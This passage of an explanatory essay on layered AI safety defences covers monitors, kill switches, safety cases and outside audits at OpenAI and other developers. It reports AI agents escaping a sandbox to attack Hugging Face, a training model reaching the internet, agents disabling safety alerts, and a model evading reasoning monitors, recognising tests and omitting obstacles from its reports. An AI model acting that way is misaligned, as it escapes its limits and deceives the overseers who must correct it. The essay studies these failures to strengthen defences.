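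OpenAI follows a version of this rule. Its guidelines on reinforcement learning, published in September 2026, advised against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reported. Graders determine what training rewards, so if they could read the reasoning and penalise suspicious thoughts, training would favour reasoning that looked innocent. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, which is more likely to be accurate if it was hidden from the grader. Training may still influence the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

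A check can also lose value without anyone training on it. If a developer saves ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alerts, that choice favours versions that hide their faults well. Shah and colleagues expect the effect to be minor in practice, which is consistent with the limits of best-of-n sampling. Picking one version out of ten can make a hidden fault at most ten times as likely, while reinforcement learning can select for hidden faults far more strongly.

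But developers also want to learn from what their monitors find. Shah and colleagues themselves hope for a virtuous cycle in which failures found during use lead to better training. One way to learn from monitors and still have a fair test is to divide them into two groups. The developer uses findings from the first group to look for the cause of a behaviour, perhaps a training task that rewarded cheating, and changes the task. The second group is reserved for testing the fix. If the fix worked, these monitors should also find less of the behaviour. Once a developer has used a reserved monitor to guide several rounds of fixes, it is no longer a fair test, and someone has to build another.

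### Stopping the harm in time

A monitor that recognises every bad action is useless if the damage is complete before anyone responds. For a layer that works by detection, the condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

Chemical engineers call the time available to respond before harm occurs the process safety time. Suppose a monitor takes one minute to flag an agent's action, a person on call takes 15 minutes to decide what to do, and cutting off the agent's access takes another four. This 20-minute response is fast enough to interrupt an agent that needs an hour to copy a database, but too slow to stop a payment that goes through in ten seconds.

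Late detection belongs in the layer's failure rate. If a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions but only 60% of those detections come in time, it stops 57% of them. The developer should also use realistic times, including how long the person on call takes at three in the morning. (The next section covers detection times that developers have reported.)

In this example, the person's part takes most of the time. OpenAI's guidelines recommend an alert that notifies someone on call and automatically pauses the training run before it causes harm, but false alarms then interrupt useful work. Shah and colleagues think few monitors are likely to be precise enough to justify shutting down a whole system on the basis of an alert alone. They would usually start with an audit and keep automatic shutdown for uses where speed is critical.

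They also describe replacing the suspicious action and investigating later, which takes fewer resources. A less capable but more trusted model can supply the replacement, or the system can ask the same model for several versions and carry out the least suspicious one. If every version looks suspicious, there is more reason for an audit. Both methods prevent the immediate harm without waiting for a person to decide.

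A developer can also slow the harm. If the company holds every payment to a new recipient for half an hour, its 20-minute response becomes fast enough. Such delays will matter more as agents speed up. If a new model copied the database ten times as fast, the time available would fall from an hour to six minutes, but the person on call would still need 15 minutes.

The time needed to stop a system may be the hardest part to estimate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many computers at once. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need. The stopping time must be counted until the last copy has stopped. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed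 to evade them.

Stopping isn't always safe either, as the hospital records example showed. Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which the fallback takes over from the main system. These would show whether the organisation could still manage without that system. This matters because an agent with bad intentions would have a reason to make itself indispensable. But a very capable agent might predict what the fallback would do and arrange matters so that the fallback also served the agent's purposes.

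### Where to put the next effort

Suppose the company from the example now knows that its true accident rate is 1 per million tasks. It can afford one of four equally expensive improvements. The figures are again invented, and we assume that containment fails equally often on whatever still reaches it.

| Improvement | Effect on the attempts that now get through | Accidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
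| More training against crude attempts | None, since no crude attempts remain | 1 |
| A second monitor that catches 90% of attempts in standard tests | Catches 10% of those the first monitor misses | 0.9 |
| A different kind of monitor that catches 60% in standard tests | Catches 50% of those the first monitor misses | 0.5 |
| Tighter containment | Fails on 0.5% of them instead of 2% | 0.25 |

Containment is the best option here, and the monitor with the better test results is nearly the worst. With other figures, training might be the best option. For example, if one faulty training task caused 80 of the 100 subtle attempts, finding and correcting it would cut accidents to 0.2 per million, as long as the remaining attempts were no harder to stop.

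The company should redo the calculation after each purchase. The first fourfold improvement in containment may only require removing unused permissions, but the next may require rebuilding the company's network. The different monitor may then be the better choice.

The company also has to do a separate calculation for each kind of accident. A deleted file with a backup and a leaked medical record could each count as one accident, but the company can recover only the file. If it added all accidents together, a large reduction in trivial ones could hide a small increase in serious ones. Chemical engineers avoid this by analysing one scenario at a time and setting stricter targets for worse outcomes.

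For AI, most of the inputs to such a calculation are still guesses, but the method is useful because the developer has to write down which guess the system's safety depends on. For example, if doubling the monitor's miss rate would take the result past the target, the miss rate is the next thing to measure.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues apply the distinction between prevention and tolerance to misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. Their first line of defence is to train a model that does not pursue bad goals. People judge the model's outputs with help from AI systems, those judgements are used to train it, and researchers search for unusual situations in which it needs more training.

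The second line is meant to prevent severe harm if the first fails. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They give it only the access its task requires, run it in a sandbox, and log and monitor its actions. Agents can have narrower permissions than people because their jobs are more specialised. A programming agent might be allowed to read the whole internet but write to only a short list of sites, which would be impractical for a human programmer.

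Shah and colleagues want the monitoring to be "decorrelated" from training, since its main purpose is to catch the failures that training did not remove. But they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to today's methods. Dung and Mai judge that the alignment techniques that fit the usual training pipeline have very similar weaknesses. If they are right, using several of these techniques in the first line of defence may give little more protection than using one, and more depends on the second line.

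### Kapoor and Narayanan's four layers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed a broader scheme in September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Its four layers are alignment, control, downstream defences and resilience. Alignment changes the model itself, and control adds measures outside it. The other two layers reduce the damage from harmful acts that get past the developer or never involved the developer. The Hungarian news site Origo gives examples from the scheme, such as using AI to detect attacks on a company's network and planning how to restore vital services after a successful attack.

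Public policy supports all four layers in this scheme. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

They argue that developers have endorsed defence in depth in principle but have given alignment by far the most attention and money. They would therefore put the next investment into control. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI did not use them. They still consider control an unsolved problem, and ask for new research, usable tools and organisational changes that make companies adopt the tools.

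This argument is about where additional effort should go, so it does not conflict with DeepMind's decision to put training first. It is strongest while cheap, well-understood controls remain unused, and will weaken as companies adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they used to be too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which matters for any layered design because an unused control provides no protection.

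| Scheme | Prevention | Tolerance by the developer | Tolerance by society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (misalignment) | Training an aligned model | Monitoring, access limits, sandboxing | Not part of the two lines |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Alignment | Control | Downstream defences, resilience |
| Singapore Consensus | Building trustworthy systems | Control after deployment | Societal resilience |

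The Singapore Consensus also has a fourth area, risk assessment, which guides the other three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a separate area for the first time, because a growing number of incidents had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough.

The outer layers deal with harms that no single developer can stop. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users is fair for models that criminals can download and alter. It is too strong for models on a company's own servers, where refusals, monitors and access limits all make misuse harder. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user whom one company turns away can switch to a less careful competitor. Good backups give a hospital some protection whichever of these models an attacker uses.

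In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the two Princeton researchers similarly argue that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. As with the internet's root servers, spreading defences helps only if they do not share a defect.

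Recovery also has to be possible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) criticises research on losing control of AI for dealing almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. He separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A plan for responding afterwards is useless in the impossible cases, so the work has to be done earlier, and he recommends immediate investment to reduce what such a system could attack.

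### Does tolerance only buy time?

Some people accept monitors and containment as extra layers but object to relying on them for a model that keeps misbehaving. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, raised this objection after OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an internal model had repeatedly worked around its restrictions. OpenAI paused the model, improved its training and monitoring, and resumed using it. Mowshowitz praised the pause but argued that the model was still inclined to do what the monitors were there to stop. He thinks catching a model's attempts to get around its restrictions is not a medium-term or long-term solution, because later models will be better at evading them.

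If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past every layer, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts may succeed more often, because an agent can learn from being blocked. OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that a model working for long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. A developer who measured the failure rate on first attempts would then underestimate it for the hundredth. Making attempts less frequent helps against weaknesses in every later layer, including those nobody has found, provided that the remaining attempts are not the hardest to stop.

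AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim, which it attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier work, that control is enough without alignment. Their 2026 essay makes the narrower and more defensible claim that alignment helps but is not enough.

Those who would rely more on tolerance reply that a developer who claims to have fixed a fault cannot verify it. If a retrained model completes a million test tasks without one unauthorised attempt, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such attempts is below about 3 per million. But this holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which the Singapore Consensus lists among the main research problems. Shah and colleagues say the field is far from being able to certify a model by understanding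 its internal workings.

Tolerance has an advantage here because developers can test it by planting a fault, as they do in control evaluations. They have no equivalent test for a cure, because they would have to show that a fault is absent. FAR.AI prefers fault tolerance, as described earlier, because of a similar doubt about whether anyone will make helper models robust in time.

But a planted fault is only as capable as the model that carries it, so good results against today's model do not show that the same layers will hold against a much more capable one. Shah and colleagues deal with this by assuming that capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort, which would leave time to repeat the tests at each stage. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as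 believing that no lab has sufficiently solved "alignment and monitoring", which correspond here to prevention and tolerance.

Supporters of gradual improvement think developers can work on prevention and tolerance together. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, adds that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. On this view, tolerance is meant to give developers time. The argument depends on the failures being visible and survivable. Zvi agrees that the method can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but not if they only block the latest symptom. He also notes that the known cases were discovered partly because the models did little to hide what they had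 done.

The doubts about verification give developers good reason to keep every layer in place after an apparent fix, but they don't justify continuing to use a model that repeatedly tries to get past those layers. A developer could set a limit on serious attempts per million tasks, then withdraw and investigate any model that exceeds it, even if no attempt has succeeded. It would have to set the limit before release, because withdrawing a model becomes much harder once customers and the company's own researchers depend on it.

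## What have AI developers' layers done in practice?

Developers' layers have caught serious misbehaviour by AI agents and led companies to halt work several times, but they have also failed in ways familiar to safety engineers. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a risky test with its sandbox as almost the only protection, and the sandbox failed. In September, OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within minutes, but staff took hours to stop the run. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, and outsiders have checked little of it.

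### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, organises the company's protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment is mainly fault prevention, and the other three are mainly fault tolerance. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the model's stage of development.

| Stage | How people use the model | Layers that carry the most weight |
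|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI's employees | Alignment, system-level controls, real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, because it cannot yet trust a model whose behaviour it is still shaping and because most training tasks don't need that access. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, which tests these barriers against current AI abilities.

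Developers cannot keep these barriers in place when a model is in everyday use. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give a deployed model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. An agent that has to send messages to be useful can also send the wrong thing to the wrong person, and a sandbox strict enough to prevent this would also stop the agent from doing its work.

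The reasoning is sound, but it means relying most on prevention at the stages where a mistake can do the most damage. The evidence that prevention has worked comes largely from earlier stages, when the model had less access and fewer chances to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment, and treats how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem.

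At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access, and they may refer the question to the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, this group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations. Senior managers, who also have commercial reasons to release the model, make the final decision to approve or reject them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

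### Anthropic and Google

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan uses much the same measures, but groups them into the two lines of defence described in the last section rather than by stage of development.

More recent accounts of Google and Anthropic are mainly about testing. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google combines automated assessments of its Gemini models with attacks by specialist teams, and assesses content safety separately from advanced capabilities. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that developers should judge whole conversations and fail a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is much stricter than judging single answers. If a model answered badly 1% of the time, independently on each turn, it would fail 18% of conversations with twenty answers.

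Anthropic also recommends running hazardous tests in restricted environments with real-time monitoring, as OpenAI emphasises during research. Anthropic's best-documented layer for models in public use is the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier. OpenAI's post is more useful for studying defence in depth because it explains which layers the company trusts at each stage and why.

### July 2026: a sandbox on its own

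In July, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of agents running on an internal research model. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials there. *OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, reports that they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

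Few other safeguards backed up the sandbox. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in this evaluation, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the agents were running under reduced safeguards. Testers can have a good reason for this, since they cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But each protection they remove leaves them relying more on the rest, and here they had removed or omitted several. The IAEA's rule against running a reactor with a layer missing addresses the same problem.

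According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the gap arose because the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. An evaluation of hacking skills fell outside both categories, although the agents in it had powerful abilities and the tools to use them.

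OpenAI then strengthened each layer. It now requires stricter isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It removed potentially vulnerable services that many workloads shared, and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service does not by itself open a route to the internet. The agents had exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, so these changes address a common cause of failure as well as a particular defect. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and improved its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task.

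Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta relied too much on a test environment. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, writes that both companies reported incidents similar to OpenAI's and traces these to tests by the contractor mentioned earlier.

### The monitors OpenAI built afterwards

OpenAI describes its enlarged monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four steps, and each uses more computing power than the one before:

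1. Activation probes, like those in Anthropic's newer classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent work, including its written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in a sandbox to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

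OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect new kinds of misbehaviour. The system therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, Diario TI reports. If the probes missed every instance of some new behaviour, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one example within about 60 occurrences. This sampling is a good way to find behaviour the probes miss, but it offers little protection against an action that is disastrous the first time.

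In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Anthropic's newer classifiers add far less, but they check only for a short list of subjects, which is an easier task.

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity to test whether the new system would have helped in July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. If that is right, staff would have had more than a day to stop the agents. The replay suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the July failure with monitoring that it was able to build within months.

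The replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle the next incident. The figures are OpenAI's own, and no outsider has published a check of them. OpenAI also built the new system knowing what had happened, so the replay does not test it on an unfamiliar attack. Live agents might change their behaviour in response to being watched, which recorded agents cannot do. A replay of one attack also does not measure false alarms, and OpenAI did not publish overall detection rates with its account of the system.

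### September 2026: a quick alarm and a slow stop

An incident on 20 September was a better test because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. A model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and got limited internet access, which it used to consult an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The rest of the response went less well. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection had taken less than a tenth of the total time. The month before, OpenAI had described a rule that staff should pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not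 establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, as a breach of network isolation probably should be, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

Even this slow response would have met the last section's time condition in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face's systems. It would be too slow against an agent that could do serious damage in an hour.

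On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room to shorten the last part of the response. Every research job that uses a model has an identification number. Whenever the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from any model. OpenAI says this happens within 35 seconds of the order. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

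*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check on the few shared routes through which all jobs get their output, because these are much easier to control than the code for individual jobs. Many different researchers write that code and change it often, so a safeguard inside it would be unreliable. This follows Sha's principle that a fault in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if the service breaks down, the models stop producing output for research until someone restores it. This protects against the service when it stops responding, but not when it wrongly approves a job.

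The 35 seconds would have helped very little in September, because most of the delay came from people deciding what to do. If the reviewer had ordered a stop on opening the alert, Control Room could have ended the run less than 19 minutes after the breach. OpenAI has not said how long an order usually takes to reach Control Room after a monitor detects a problem. CIOL also notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

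People are also not always available to decide. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from sending urgent alerts around the clock for all its work. As of late October, only alerts from frontier training could wake someone at night. Others had to wait for working hours, and OpenAI had turned off staff alerts about its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours if nobody saw it until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice as long as the agents needed in July. OpenAI was working on an automatic pause that would trigger when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would remove much of this weakness.

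### When a layer led to a halt

OpenAI has stopped or delayed its own work several times, which is a form of recovery on the scale of a whole company.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI halted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | The model had worked around its restrictions |
| July and August | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra |
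| From 7 August | Internal work on its Astra model, until that work met stricter security controls | Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards |

The August halt on Astra, described by Infosecurity Magazine, was a response to tests of the model's abilities rather than to anything the model had done. Of these cases, it comes closest to what the layers are meant to do. In the July and September incidents, fault tolerance took effect only after a model had already crossed a boundary.

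Some of the halts also led to better prevention, though only after incidents had occurred. After the first halt, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into tests and retrained the model. Better results on those tests coincided with safer behaviour when employees used the model again. This is more informative than a good score alone because it checks the tests against real use.

A halt depends on managers accepting the delay. OpenAI has complained that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants common standards so that cautious developers do not lose ground. Anthropic also put off pretraining new frontier models for six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια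 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI calls a model monitorable if monitors can reliably detect its mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing its plan down. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessors. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

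The trend continued with the next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it anyway, with what the company calls its strongest safeguards yet.

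This weakens more than the monitoring layer. As an invented example, suppose that a sandbox fails on 1% of escape attempts and that the monitors miss 5% of the escapes. One attempt in 2,000 then succeeds unnoticed. If the next model is better at hiding its intentions and the monitors miss half of the escapes, the figure rises to 1 in 200. If that model is also better at escaping and the sandbox fails on 5% of attempts, it rises to 1 in 40. Both layers are still in place, but a single cause, the model's greater capability, has weakened them both.

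The safety reviews are also less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. In a recent study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but they are less useful for estimating how often a particular model will misbehave.

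Zvi thinks that monitoring a model's reasoning is no longer useful, or soon won't be, in the cases that matter most. He concedes that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. Actions are harder to disguise than reasoning, because an agent that hides its plan to copy a database still has to make the copy. But monitoring only the actions gives less warning, and an agent may be able to interfere with the monitor. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and the company had no satisfying explanation.

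To avoid teaching models to hide misbehaviour, OpenAI doesn't lower the reward or remove the example when a monitor flags a model's behaviour in training. As a result, training may keep rewarding that behaviour unless a separate grader penalises it.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and that they show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models reliably. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. In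 effect, OpenAI is admitting that monitoring, a layer it relies on at every stage, could become unreliable as models improve.

### Safety cases

A list of layers does not show that they are enough. Safety-critical industries therefore require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state a claim, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each.

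The main claim in a safety case for a training run might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company. The supporting claims might be that the model rarely tries to leave its sandbox, that few attempts succeed, and that staff would stop a successful one in time. A good safety case would also have to show that the attempts that defeat the sandbox are not the ones the monitors miss. If OpenAI had written a safety case like this before the July evaluation, it would have had no evidence for the claim about monitoring.

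OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express reports, they recommend manual checks of training data, tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and limits on how often a model may recognise tests before the developer has to stop. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, where OpenAI relies most on alignment.

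By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This makes the safety case a separate layer, since a job without one should not start. The protection it gives depends on how critically someone reads it.

### Who checks from outside?

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent three weeks in July and August trying to defeat the version of OpenAI's internal monitoring that was in use before the company expanded it. Among other weaknesses, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have escaped review. OpenAI says it has corrected most of the problems and is still working on one. This was a pilot in which OpenAI could withhold confidential details, and the testers did not assess the later changes. The testers still found gaps in a working layer that OpenAI's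 own account of its design would not have revealed.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may see some of the material that the company's own researchers use, including unreleased versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will assess four claims:

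- Training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Much of the evidence for the second and third claims holds only if the fourth is true. A record without detected sabotage is reassuring only if monitors would have noticed sabotage, and Astra's greater control over its reasoning makes it harder to show that they would have.

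OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the agreements and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, which is more than these terms give them.

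OpenAI also voluntarily publishes some of its failures. In September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Other developers can use such reports to look for the same weakness in their own layers, though OpenAI decides which cases to include.

Governments have so far mostly offered help. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while developers are still building a model. A check just before release would come too late for these risks, as it would have in July and September. The institute plans to work with developers on best practices that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements.
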